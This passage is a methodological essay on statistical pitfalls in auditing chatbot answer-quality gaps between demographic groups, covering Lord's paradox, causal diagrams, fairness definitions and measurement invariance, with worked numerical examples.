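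Vohra and Ravikiran set their bounds in advance at the gaps an earlier study had published, including 0.067 positions in a ranking of candidates. Their first estimate for rankings was +0.03, but its interval ran from −0.15 to +0.20, too wide to rule out a gap of the published size. After collecting 12,000 more rankings of individual applicants, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions in hiring, but penalties of up to 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in medical triage remained possible. They also planted artificial gaps in the data to test whether their method could find them. It recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

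A real gap can still pass an equivalence test. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) studies whether fairness audits give the same verdict when a model runs under different numerical settings. It reports a gap of 0.039 with an interval from 0.032 to 0.046, which lies within the equivalence bounds of 0.05 but excludes zero. The verdict was also fragile, because the p-value for equivalence rose from 0.0012 to 0.089 under another setting.

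### Opposite gaps that average to zero

The regression assumes that a higher score helps both groups equally. Suppose instead that an extra standard deviation adds 6 points in group A and 14 in group B. With equally large groups, the regression averages these slopes to 10, and the audit still finds a raw gap of 6, a score difference of 0.6 and a group term of exactly zero. Yet group B gets responses 8 points worse than group A among users with a score of −1.3, and 8 points better among users with a score of 0.7. A company that saw only the group term would not know that the chatbot serves the least capable members of group B badly.

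An interaction, this time between group and score, reveals this:

quality = a + g × B + b × score + d × (B × score) + error

Here d is the difference between the slopes, 14 − 6 = 8. The coefficient g is now the gap at a score of 0 instead of an average gap, so the auditor should report the gap at several scores. Group B is 2.4 points ahead at group A's average score and 2.4 points behind at its own average score.

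Economists meet the same problem in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which uses separate regressions for two groups to split a gap into a part that the groups' characteristics explain and an unexplained part. With group A's slope, the score explains 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 points of the raw gap and leaves 2.4 points against group B. With group B's slope, it explains 14 × 0.6 = 8.4 points, more than the whole gap, and leaves 2.4 points in group B's favour. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for reversals like this in deaths among men and women in intensive care. With linear regression, at least one part of the gap changed sign in 27 of 139 subsets of the patients, though only 2 of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. More flexible models produced more reversals, so better machine learning does not solve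 the problem. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both versions of the decomposition.

The regression's average of unequal gaps also depends on each group's share of the sample. Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, shows that the smaller group's average gap gets the larger weight. In an example from Farahat (2026), *Who Is the Regression About?*, 13% of job advertisements were for remote work, but the regression coefficient put 81% of its weight on the pay difference for those jobs. If group B made up 13% of the users in the hypothetical audit, the two unequal slopes would produce a group term of −1.8 instead of zero, even though the model would treat every user exactly as before. This weighting is fairly convenient for an auditor worried about a minority, because the group term mostly reflects the gap among the minority's own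 users.

The regression also gives the most weight per person to scores where the two groups are evenly mixed, as Hazlett and Shinkre (2024) explain in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*. If the auditor sorts users into score bands and includes a separate term for each band, a band's weight is its number of A users times its number of B users, divided by its total number of users.

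| Score band | A users | B users | Gap within the band | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 360 | B is 5 points behind | 36 |
| Middle | 100 | 100 | B is 3.6 points ahead | 50 |
| High | 360 | 40 | None | 36 |

The group term is zero because 5 × 36 equals 3.6 × 50. But most B users are in the low band, and across all 500 B users, the average gap is about 2.9 points behind A users in the same band. To avoid this problem, Hazlett and Shinkre recommend fitting the groups separately or adding interactions, then averaging the gaps over a population the researcher chooses. An auditor who cares about group B should average over group B's users.

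Estimating an interaction precisely takes more data than estimating the group term. With 200 users per group, the interval for the gap at a score of −1.3 extends about 4.3 points either side, compared with 3 for the group term. An auditor who finds no significant interaction may again mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that the effect is zero. A straight-line interaction can also miss a gap that affects only users in the middle of the score range.

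### Where few users share the same scores

An auditor can compare users with equal scores only if both groups contain such users. If scores follow a bell curve in each group and the averages are 0.6 standard deviations apart, the two curves overlap by about 76%, which leaves plenty of comparable users. If the averages are 3 standard deviations apart, the overlap is about 13%. A gap that large could occur if an auditor used a test of academic English to compare people with doctorates and people who left school at 16.

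With so little overlap, the zero depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises with the score in a straight line. Suppose quality rises 10 points per standard deviation within each group, the groups' average scores are three standard deviations apart, and the raw gap is 30 points. The regression then gives a group term of 30 − 10 × 3 = 0. But if quality were flat over one standard deviation in the sparsely populated middle, the difference in scores would account for only 20 points, and the language model could be penalising group B by the other 10. Flachaire and Picard (2025) note in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* that regressions fitted separately to each group may extrapolate into regions where one group has no counterparts. Weighting users to make the groups comparable can instead give a few unusual users enormous weights.

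Flachaire and Picard also examine a method that predicts the outcome from people's characteristics without including their group. An auditor might similarly predict quality from the score alone, then compare the average prediction errors for groups A and B. This understates a real gap because it attributes some of the group difference to the score. If the groups are the same size and their average scores differ by 0.6 standard deviations, a 4-point penalty would appear as 3.7 points. If the averages differ by 2 standard deviations, it would appear as 2 points.

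A safer approach is to restrict the claim to users who have counterparts in the other group. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2016) proposes overlap weights, which weight each person by the probability that someone with the same characteristics belongs to the other group. A user in group B gets a large weight if their score is common in group A, and a very small one if users in group A almost never get that score. This avoids extreme weights, but the result describes only the users in the overlap. If the least capable members of group B have no counterparts in group A, no reweighting will show how the model would have served equally capable users in group A.

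### What a larger sample cannot fix

An auditor could follow all of this advice and still miss the hidden penalty. Suppose she collects data from a million users and the groups overlap well. The interval around the adjusted gap shrinks to a small fraction of a point, and the equivalence test passes easily. But the score understates everyone in group B by the same 0.4 standard deviations, and the model penalises them all by the same 4 points. These effects cancel, so the gap is zero at every score and the interaction is zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, makes the general point that an interval's coverage, meaning how often such intervals contain the true value, implies nothing about causation.

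Farahat's study of job advertisements shows that a large sample does not remove the bias caused by errors in a variable when those errors are related to the outcome. A language model labelled 35,618 advertisements as remote or not. It missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid better than the ones it caught. The estimated pay difference between remote and other jobs was 0.086 on a logarithmic scale. It rose to 0.14 after Farahat corrected the error by having people and a model reread a sample of the advertisements without seeing the salaries. In 200 resamples of the same size, the 95% interval from the uncorrected regression never contained the true coefficient. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval without moving it closer to that coefficient.

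## Deciding whether the score belongs in the regression

Very different causes can produce the same regression results, so an auditor needs other grounds for deciding whether to control for the score. A causal diagram is a good way to set these out. It has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, so a reader who disagrees can dispute a particular arrow instead of the whole analysis. The auditor should take five steps:

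1. Write down the question. "How much does having another native language worsen people's answers, by any route?" asks for a total effect. "Does the model give these users worse answers when their prompts are equally good?" asks for a direct effect.
2. Draw the group, the score and the outcome. Add anything that influences at least two of them, even if there is no data on it.
3. Work out from the arrows whether the score is a confounder, a mediator, a proxy for group membership or a common result of two causes. It may be more than one of these.
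4. Control for a confounder. Control for a mediator only if the question is about a direct effect. Leave out a proxy or a common result.
5. Do all this before running the regression, because it is tempting to prefer whichever diagram gives a convenient answer.

### Working through the roles of a prompt rating

Suppose the score rates how well each user writes prompts. It can hardly be a confounder if the groups are native speakers of different languages, since skill with a chatbot doesn't affect anyone's native language. But it can be one if users choose their group. For example, some bilingual users in an audit might write to the chatbot in Hindi and others in English. If skilled users have noticed that English works better, skill influences both the choice of language and the quality of the answers. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of language should then control for skill, perhaps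 using a rating of earlier prompts.

When the groups are defined by native language, the rating is more likely to be a mediator, because it reflects fluency. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 34% of the women, but within departments the rates were about the same. Gender influenced which department people applied to, and the department influenced their chances of admission. The comparison within departments therefore covers only the direct path from gender to admission, while the overall comparison also includes the path through department.

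The rating is a proxy if it mostly records group membership. For example, a rater might mark down spellings typical of a dialect even though they don't make the request less clear. Jung and colleagues give the extreme example of controlling for voice pitch when testing for gender bias, which would usually make discrimination look smaller than it is. The auditor should leave a proxy rating out of the regression, or have someone rate the prompts again after standardizing the spelling.

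Finally, group membership and the outcome may both affect the rating. People often rewrite a prompt after a bad answer. If the auditor rates the whole conversation, the rating depends partly on the user's native language and partly on how good the answers were. Comparing users with equal ratings then distorts the gap, whichever effect the auditor wants to measure. Such a rating is not really a prior score, so the auditor can fix the problem by rating only the first prompt.

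### Lord's paradox

The best-known dispute about controlling for an earlier measurement began with a 1967 note by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) quotes it at length. In Lord's example, a university wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs by sex. It weighs every student in September and again in June. Many students gain or lose weight, but the distribution of weights for each sex is the same in June as in September.

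Two statisticians look at the data. The first compares the averages and finds no evidence that the diet, or anything else, has affected either sex. The second regresses June weight on September weight and sex, which has the same form as the auditor's regression that includes the score. He finds that boys gained significantly more than girls who started at the same weight.

Lord gave no figures, but *Addendum on Lord's Paradox* simulates the story with girls who average 75 kg and boys who average 85 kg. The standard deviation within each sex is 5 kg, and the correlation between September and June weights is 0.7. The two results are then

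difference in average gain = (85 − 85) − (75 − 75) = 0 kg

difference at equal September weight = 10 − 0.7 × 10 = 3 kg

Suppose a girl and a boy both weigh 80 kg in September. She is heavy for a girl, so her expected weight in June is 78.5 kg, closer to the girls' average. He is light for a boy, so his expected weight is 81.5 kg. The boy's expected June weight is 3 kg higher than the girl's whenever the two start at the same weight. Each group's average stays the same because its light members gain as much as its heavy members lose.

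The statistician Senn, in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing*, attributes the disagreement to how much each method subtracts. Both start from the 10 kg difference in June. The first statistician subtracts all of the September difference, and the second subtracts only 0.7 of it, the fraction given by the regression slope. They would agree if the slope were 1 or if boys and girls had started with the same average weight.

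Lord thought there was "no logical or statistical procedure that can be counted on" to allow properly for preexisting differences. In 1969 he gave an example much closer to a model audit. A group of underprivileged students gets lower college grades than a comparison group, but it also started college with lower aptitude scores. The question is whether the scores account for the difference in grades. Lord deliberately chose two variables on different scales so that nobody would be tempted to subtract one from the other, which leaves only the choice of whether to adjust for aptitude.

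### Three readings of the paradox

Holland, writing this time with the statistician Donald Rubin, replied that both descriptions are correct. Boys and girls gained equally on average, and boys gained more than girls of the same initial weight. But neither description answers the university's question about the effect of the diet, because every student ate the same food. The effect depends on what the students would have weighed on some other diet. If they would all have stayed at their September weights, the diet had no average effect on either sex. If boys' and girls' June weights would instead have followed the same line, with a slope of 0.7, the diet added 3 kg more to the boys. The university cannot test either assumption with its data.

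On this reading, the −6 and the 0 in the hypothetical audit both correctly describe how the users fared. To make a causal claim, the auditor would have to name something that could have been different, such as the wording of the prompts, and then assume something about the answers users would have got, since the audit contains none of those answers.

Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, thinks this leaves Lord's question open, because it does not say when to adjust. He treats sex as the cause. Sex influences September weight, which influences June weight, so September weight is a mediator. The second statistician estimated the direct effect of sex, 3 kg in the simulated figures. The first estimated the total effect on weight gain. Being a boy adds 10 kg in September, of which only 7 kg carries over to June, so this route reduces the gain by 3 kg:

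total effect on gain = 3 + (7 − 10) = 0 kg

If Pearl's diagram fits the audit, −6 is the total effect of group membership and 0 is the direct effect. In that case, an auditor who concludes that the gap has no demographic cause has estimated the direct effect but made a claim about the total effect.

Pearl contrasts this with a version by Wainer and Brown, in which students eat in one of two dining rooms and heavier students tend to choose room B. September weight now influences the choice of room, so it is a confounder, and Pearl concludes that the second statistician is right and the first is wrong. The bilingual users who choose between Hindi and English are like these students. The data can look the same in both versions, as with exercise and obesity, because only the direction of the arrow between weight and group has changed.

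Senn disagrees with Pearl about the dining rooms. Each room serves one diet to everybody, so a comparison of diets has only two units, the rooms, however many students eat in them. The regression adjusts with the slope among students within a room, but the comparison needs the slope between rooms, which nobody can estimate from two rooms. The usual standard error is also too small if the rooms differ in other ways. Senn simulated 20 pairs of dining rooms in which one diet always made students 5 kg lighter than the other. When the rooms also varied at random, the adjusted analysis gave results that looked precise but favoured one diet in some pairs and the other diet in others. Without this variation, the results favoured the same diet in every pair.

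This matters for an audit when the suspected cause acts on a whole group at once. Suppose a company serves Hindi speakers with one model and English speakers with another, and an auditor wants to know whether the first model is worse. Even with a million users, she has only two models to compare and can't separate their effects from everything else that differs between the two populations. Data from more languages and models might help. Senn (2022), in *Lauding Lord*, distinguishes the halls from the diets because each hall might have served the other diet, and a finding about diets may interest people elsewhere. Likewise, the company could try the other model on Hindi speakers. Senn's objection applies much less to a purely descriptive claim about how these two sets of users fared.

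### When something else affects both the score and the outcome

An auditor who wants only the direct effect may still not get it from the adjusted gap. Pearl's reading of Lord's story assumes that no unmeasured variable influences both September and June weight. If one does, the regression gives a wrong estimate of the direct effect.

Pearl uses the birth-weight paradox to illustrate the problem. Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to have a low birth weight, and low-weight babies are much more likely to die. Yet among low-weight babies, those whose mothers smoke are less likely to die than the others. This is because a low-weight baby whose mother does not smoke probably has a low weight for some other reason, and the other causes tend to be more dangerous. Comparing babies of equal weight therefore compares smoking with more dangerous causes of low weight, and does not show that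 smoking protects babies.

The same can happen with a prompt rating. Suppose that experts in a subject write better prompts about it, and also get better answers for reasons that the rating misses, such as knowing which facts to include. The two groups are equally expert, and the auditor has no measure of expertise. With the rating and expertise both in within-group standard deviations, let

rating = −0.6 × B + 0.5 × expertise + other influences

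quality = 70 − 3 × B + 5 × rating + 10 × expertise + error

The model gives group B answers 3 points worse than it gives equally expert users in group A with equal ratings. Group B's lower ratings cost it another 5 × 0.6 = 3 points, which makes the raw gap −6. But within each group, users whose ratings are one standard deviation higher are also 0.5 standard deviations more expert on average. The slope on the rating is therefore 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10, and

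adjusted gap = −6 − 10 × (−0.6) = 0

The 3-point penalty no longer appears. Writing in a second language lowers a user's rating, so a group B user needs more expertise than a group A user to get the same rating. Among users with equal ratings, group B is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 standard deviations more expert. That extra expertise adds 3 points, which exactly offsets the penalty.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the unmeasured variable is task difficulty, and people write more careful prompts for difficult tasks but still get worse answers. If the coefficient on difficulty is −10 and the coefficient on the rating is 15, the estimated gap is still zero even though group B has a 3-point advantage. In both cases the size of the error is the effect of the unmeasured variable times its association with the rating times the group difference in ratings, or 10 × 0.5 × 0.6. An auditor who cannot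 measure expertise can at least try plausible values in this formula and report how large a penalty the estimate could be missing.

Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, simulated a version of Lord's students in which the true direct effect of sex on June weight was 6 kg. When physical activity influenced both weights and the regression left it out, the estimate was 2.4 kg. When the September weights contained random error but activity had no influence, the estimate was 7.8 kg. With both problems, it was 5.3 kg, closer to the truth only because the two biases partly offset each other. Comparing average gains, as the first statistician did, gave an estimate of zero every time.

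Tennant and colleagues conclude that the two statisticians were both asking about the direct effect, using methods whose biases usually point in opposite directions. Treating the direct effect as the only question goes too far for an audit, because a company might want to know either the total or the direct effect. But the simulation is a good reason not to treat an adjusted gap as a direct effect without further evidence.

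Measuring the missing variable helps, but adding it to the regression may not be enough. In the simulation, sex also influenced physical activity, so controlling for activity would remove part of the effect of sex on June weight. Tennant and colleagues instead used g-computation, which models the outcome for each combination of sex and September weight while accounting for activity. This recovered the 6 kg, but only when the September weights contained no random error. An auditor would face the same difficulty if group membership had influenced users' expertise, for instance through their schooling.

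*Addendum on Lord's Paradox* raises a more basic objection to Pearl's diagram. September weight may hardly influence June weight, because both may be noisy measurements of a stable long-run weight. Data simulated on this assumption reproduce Lord's picture, including the 3 kg difference, even though sex affects June weight only through long-run weight. A rating of last month's prompts raises the same worry. Those prompts did not cause this month's answers, and they predict them mainly because both reflect the same skill.

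### Fairness measures and the judgments they need

Algorithmic fairness researchers have written formal definitions that state explicitly what to hold equal, but someone still has to decide which differences are legitimate.

The closest to the auditor's regression is conditional statistical parity. It requires a good result to be equally likely in both groups among cases that share some characteristic v:

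P(good result | v, group A) = P(good result | v, group B)

*Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of a model that detects toxic comments. The auditor might compare comments about different demographic groups only within the same topic or language. Similarly, when v is a prompt rating, an adjusted gap of zero roughly means that groups with the same rating get equal results, averaged over the ratings. The auditor has to judge whether v is an acceptable reason for unequal results, which is the question of allowability again.

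In practice, v is often predicted by another model. Prost and colleagues calculate how much prediction errors can distort the measured gap. Even if the predictions have at least 90% precision and 90% recall in each group (at most a tenth of the cases labelled v are wrong, and at most a tenth of the true cases are missed), the measured gap can be off by as much as 20 percentage points in the worst case. The error is smaller under further assumptions about the data, but an auditor should check these before relying on them.

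*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's group been different only along the unfair pathways in the causal diagram. Effects along other pathways are allowed. Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the judgment this requires with a hiring system in which political belief affects candidates' community service records and home addresses, both of which the employer considers. They suggest that a difference arising through community service may be acceptable, while one arising through home addresses usually is not.

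*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) shows with an example why one score may not be enough. Race influences applicants' educational opportunities, which influence their admissions test scores in two ways. Better schooling prepares students for college, which raises their scores. It may also give them coaching for the test, which raises their scores without preparing them any better. A college might think it acceptable for race to affect admission through preparation but not through coaching. Controlling for the test score blocks both paths, because both pass through it. A prompt rating has the same defect if native language affects it both by making some requests unclear and by making others merely sound foreign. An auditor who accepts only lack of clarity as a reason for worse answers needs a separate measure of clarity.

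Principal fairness avoids asking what would have happened had someone belonged to another group. It has its roots in the dispute about mediators. As Pearl tells it, the statistician R. A. Fisher had mistakenly recommended adjusting for a mediator, and Rubin concluded that direct and indirect effects often mislead people. With Constantine Frangakis, Rubin proposed classifying people by how a treatment would affect them. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, turn these classes, called principal strata, into a definition of fairness:

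P(decision | stratum, group) = P(decision | stratum)

In their example, a judge decides whether to detain people before trial. The strata depend on whether each person would commit a new crime if detained and whether they would if released. "Safe" people would not commit one in either case, and "dangerous" people would in both. The judge detains 20% of the safe people and 80% of the dangerous people in each group, and the rates in the other two strata are also equal across groups, so the decisions satisfy principal fairness. The judge still detains 50% of group A and only 44% of group B, because more of group A is in the dangerous stratum.

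A chatbot company might use this definition if it sends some requests to a stronger and more expensive model. The strata would depend on whether each user would solve her problem with both models, only one of them, or neither. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same request, so the company would need an experiment or strong assumptions to estimate the strata. It would also have to choose which outcome to measure, since a rule can be fair for solving problems but unfair for saving time. The definition also takes the strata as given. Imai and Jiang acknowledge that racial discrimination can affect which stratum people are in, so a fair result under this definition does not rule out a demographic cause.

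Nilforoshan and colleagues warn against using such causal definitions to design decisions. They prove that, in college admissions, rules that satisfy them almost always admit a class that is worse for everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity. Under one prominent definition, the college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability. The result matters less for an audit of answer quality, which measures a gap and has no fixed number of places to allocate. It would matter more if the company used the audit's measure to decide who gets the stronger model.

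### Included-variable bias

Included-variable bias is error that arises because a regression controls for something it should have left out, given the question. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, work through a simplified version of the Duke Power case. Employees without a high school diploma are never promoted, and for those with one the chance of promotion equals their experience, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the employees are Black and half are White, and experience is unrelated to race. Suppose 30% of the Black employees and 70% of the White employees have diplomas. Average experience is 0.5, so the promotion rates are

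Black employees: 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%

White employees: 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%

A regression that controls only for experience finds the gap of 20 percentage points. If it also controls for the diploma and its interaction with experience, the gap is zero, however large the sample. This zero correctly shows that the company treats Black and White employees with the same diploma status and experience alike. Treating them differently would be what US law calls disparate treatment. But the zero is badly wrong as a measure of disparate impact, which concerns whether a rule harms a group without adequate justification. The two questions remain different for an auditor of a chatbot, who may not be applying either doctrine, since disparate impact law covers only certain areas such as employment and housing.

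Leaving variables out can also mislead. A regression of loan decisions that omits payment history may suggest discrimination where there is none. Some variables are hard to classify. A postcode can be a proxy for race where housing is segregated, but it may also carry information that a lender has good reason to use. Jung and colleagues suggest a compromise called risk-adjusted regression. The analyst first uses all the available data to estimate how well each person meets the legitimate criterion, and then controls only for this estimate. They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, estimating each person's chance of carrying a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than White people with the same estimated risk, and these gaps were substantially larger than in a regression with all the usual controls.

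The best argument for adjusting in a chatbot audit is that it lets us compare the answers given to users with the same needs. Suppose many people in group B run small businesses and ask about tax, while people in group A mostly want help with emails. Tax questions are harder, so group B will get worse answers on average, even if the model answers any given question equally well for both groups. Controlling for difficulty removes this part of the gap.

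The best argument against controlling for the score is that it may measure the cause of the gap, in which case controlling for it would explain the gap away. Jung and colleagues mention redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate. A similar problem arises if a chatbot copes badly with second-language English, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. If the auditor controls for fluency, the company can truthfully report that group B's answers are as good as those of other users who write equally poor prompts, even though group B still gets worse answers overall.

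Both arguments can apply to the same prompt rating, because it may reflect how difficult the request is as well as how fluently the user wrote it. An auditor can try to separate the two by having one expert summarize each request in plain language and a second expert, who sees only the summary, rate its difficulty. She can then control for difficulty but not fluency. If she cannot separate them, she should report the gap with and without the rating and state which question each figure is meant to answer.

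Even a legitimate reason for a gap may not justify it. Jung and colleagues explain that under US disparate impact law, an employer can show that a harmful rule serves a legitimate goal and still lose if a feasible alternative would do less harm. A company that blames a gap on unclear prompts could face a similar question about whether its chatbot could close much of the gap by asking users what they meant.

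## Checking that the score means the same in every group

Suppose the auditor's question does call for controlling for users' skill. What she actually controls for is a score, and two equally skilled users may get different scores because they belong to different groups. Measurement invariance is the requirement that this does not happen. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, give the general definition:

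f(score | trait, group) = f(score | trait)

Here f is the distribution of scores. Among users with the same amount of the trait, scores must have the same average and spread in groups A and B. The groups may still differ in the trait itself. If group B is less skilled on average, an invariant score will correctly be lower on average for that group.

If the test has several parts, an auditor can check whether they relate to each other in the same way in both groups. She can't compare equally skilled users directly, because nobody can observe skill itself.

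### Four tests of the score

Multi-group factor analysis treats each part of a test as a regression on the trait:

X = intercept + loading × trait + error

X might be a user's score on the vocabulary questions in a quiz about writing prompts. The intercept is the expected score of a user whose trait is zero, and the loading is the number of points that each additional unit of the trait adds. The error includes luck and any ability that only these questions require. The researcher fits the model to both groups, then constrains more of its parameters to be equal across the groups at each step. If the fit gets clearly worse at some step, the groups probably differ in the parameters constrained at that step.

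| What the researcher makes equal | What a good fit permits |
|---|---|
| Structure (the same parts reflect the same traits) | Speaking of the same traits in both groups |
| Loadings | Comparing how strongly the trait goes with other variables in each group |
| Intercepts | Comparing the groups' average scores |
| Error variances | Assuming that equally skilled users have the same chance of any given score |

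Each row adds to the ones above it. Wicherts and Dolan test the error variances before the intercepts, but the order makes little difference. When researchers make the intercepts equal, they need to let the groups' averages on the trait differ. Otherwise a real difference in skill would look like a fault in the test.

A score can have equal loadings across groups and still understate one group's skill. Suppose the quiz contains English idioms that lower every group B member's score by two points. Because everyone in the group loses the same amount, the correlations among the quiz's parts stay the same, and so do the loadings. The loss appears only in the intercept. An auditor who checks only the loadings will mistake it for a lack of skill.

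The intercept test can find such a penalty because a real difference in the trait should be largest on the parts with the highest loadings. If group B is 0.6 standard deviations less skilled, it should be 3 points behind on a part with a loading of 5 and 1.2 points behind on a part with a loading of 2. If it is 4 points behind on the second part, the difference in skill cannot explain the other 2.8 points.

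Researchers have often skipped this test. Wicherts examined 110 factor-analytic studies of invariance published in psychology journals in 2005, and only 27 had tested the intercepts. Of the 69 whose abstracts reported invariance, only 16 could rule out a difference in intercepts.

### A test that understated children's ability

Wicherts and Dolan use the RAKIT, a Dutch children's intelligence test with 12 subtests, to show how much this can matter. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues had earlier studied whether the test was suitable for the children of immigrants. They looked for bias in single items, checked whether scores predicted school grades in the same way across groups, and compared the loadings, but they did not test the intercepts. They found only small problems and concluded that the test was highly valid for these children.

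The reanalysis used a four-trait model to compare 196 children from the Dutch majority with 131 children of Moroccan or Turkish descent, all about seven years old. Making the loadings equal across groups raised chi-square, a measure of misfit, by only 4.6 for eight added restrictions (p = 0.80). The error variances were also equal, except on one memory subtest. Making the intercepts equal also added eight restrictions but raised chi-square by 69.9, an increase that would almost never happen by chance and that came from three subtests.

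| Subtest | Expected difference (trait difference × loading) | Observed difference | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal Meaning | 5.83 × 0.74 = 4.3 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Learning Names | 0.63 × 1.21 = 0.8 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Storytelling | 4.00 × 0.75 = 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

Verbal Meaning tests Dutch vocabulary, and Learning Names uses names from Dutch fairy tales. The unexplained differences add up to 13.8 points, which the test's manual converts to 7 IQ points, or almost half a standard deviation. This is enough to affect a child's schooling, since the Dutch education ministry used IQ cut-offs such as 70 and 85 to select children for special education. It would also be enough to mislead an auditor, since in the hidden-penalty case the score had to understate group B by only 0.4 standard deviations to hide a 4-point penalty.

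Whether an intercept difference counts as bias depends on what the score is used for. If a school uses Verbal Meaning to find out who needs help with Dutch vocabulary, the scores may be accurate. They are misleading only as a measure of general ability. Similarly, a quiz full of English idioms may be a fair test of users' English but a poor one of their skill with a chatbot.

The estimate of 7 points assumes that the other nine subtests were unbiased, and every analysis of this kind needs a similar assumption. If working in a second language lowered group B's score on each part of a quiz in proportion to that part's loading, the result would look exactly like lower skill, and the quiz would pass all four tests. A quiz entirely in English could easily have this problem, so parts that need little English are worth including. An auditor with only one overall rating per prompt cannot run the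 tests. She would need separate ratings, such as those for content, organization and vocabulary that Zhou and colleagues collected.

Intercept differences also occur in large, professionally made tests. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, analysed the SAT scores and the school and college grades of students at 176 American colleges, comparing groups within each college's intake for a given year. For the SAT mathematics section, they rejected measurement invariance in 74.5% of the comparisons of Black and White students and 29.9% of those of Hispanic and White students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than White students with the same standing on the common factor. They found no such differences in the writing section.

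### How random error leaves a gap

A score that passes all four tests still contains random error, which can produce an adjusted gap even when equally capable users get equally good answers. Suppose the whole 6-point gap in the hypothetical audit arises because group B is 0.6 standard deviations less capable, and each standard deviation of capability corresponds to 10 points. Suppose also that the score is capability plus random error, on the same scale, with a reliability of 0.8.

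Users with high scores are then partly lucky, and users with low scores partly unlucky. Differences in score within a group therefore exaggerate differences in capability, and the slope shrinks in proportion to the reliability:

estimated slope = 10 × 0.8 = 8

The error averages out over a whole group, so the difference between the groups' average scores is still 0.6:

adjusted gap = 6 − 8 × 0.6 = 6 − 4.8 = 1.2

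The regression shows group B 1.2 points behind group A at equal scores, although group membership has no direct effect on the answers.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools. In a simulation of 120 days, sales and drownings had a correlation of 0.49, which disappeared after an adjustment for the recorded temperature. Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, and a correlation of 0.33 remained after the adjustment. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, they found a spurious association in 92% of the runs.

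Large samples make this worse, because the association that remains after adjustment is real in the data and more data make it easier to detect. A standard significance test should give a false positive 5% of the time. With a reliability of 0.8, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a rate of 9% for samples of 300 and 25% for samples of 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations in the larger samples. With a reliability of 0.4, the rates are 19% and 76%. If ratings in the hypothetical audit vary around the regression line with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 1.2-point gap will be statistically significant about 12% of the time with 200 users per group, nearly 70% with 2,000, and almost always with 20,000.

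In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, false positives are most common when reliability is between about 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range, the variables are so noisy that hardly any association is detectable. This drop in false positives is less reassuring for an audit, because the simulations gave both predictors the same reliability, whereas auditors usually know users' groups fairly accurately. Controlling for a very noisy score would then leave most of the raw gap in place.

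An auditor who knows the score's reliability can correct for measurement error. Dividing the slope of 8 by 0.8 gives the true slope of 10, and the adjusted gap becomes 6 − 10 × 0.6 = 0. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which allow for the error while estimating the regression, but warn that these can need surprisingly large samples. When Culpepper and colleagues allowed for error in the SAT data, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences between groups' regression intercepts were no longer significant.

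### Why an exact zero can be a warning

If an unbiased but noisy score should leave a gap of 1.2 points, an auditor who finds no gap should ask why. Predictive invariance means that the regression of the outcome on the score is the same in every group, so the adjusted gap is zero. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, by Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, summarizes a general result about it that the psychometrician Roger Millsap proved in the 1990s. In the one-factor case, if groups differ in the trait and the score is imperfect, measurement invariance and predictive invariance generally cannot both hold.

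The numbers in the example show why:

1. The score measures both groups in the same way, so measurement invariance holds.
2. A user from each group scores −0.3. Because the score is partly luck, the best estimate of a user's capability lies between the score and the average of the user's own group. With a reliability of 0.8, it is 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average.
3. For the user in group A, this gives 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.24. For the user in group B, it gives 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.36.
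4. Each standard deviation of capability is worth 10 points, so the expected quality is 67.6 for the first user and 66.4 for the second.
5. The scores are equal but the expected outcomes differ by 1.2 points, so predictive invariance fails.

The difference would disappear if the score were perfectly reliable or the groups were equally capable on average. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, derives the same result for comparisons of individuals. When loadings, intercepts and reliability are equal across groups, the expected trait levels of two people from different groups with the same score differ by the difference in group averages times one minus the reliability. In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 standard deviations, or 1.2 points of quality.

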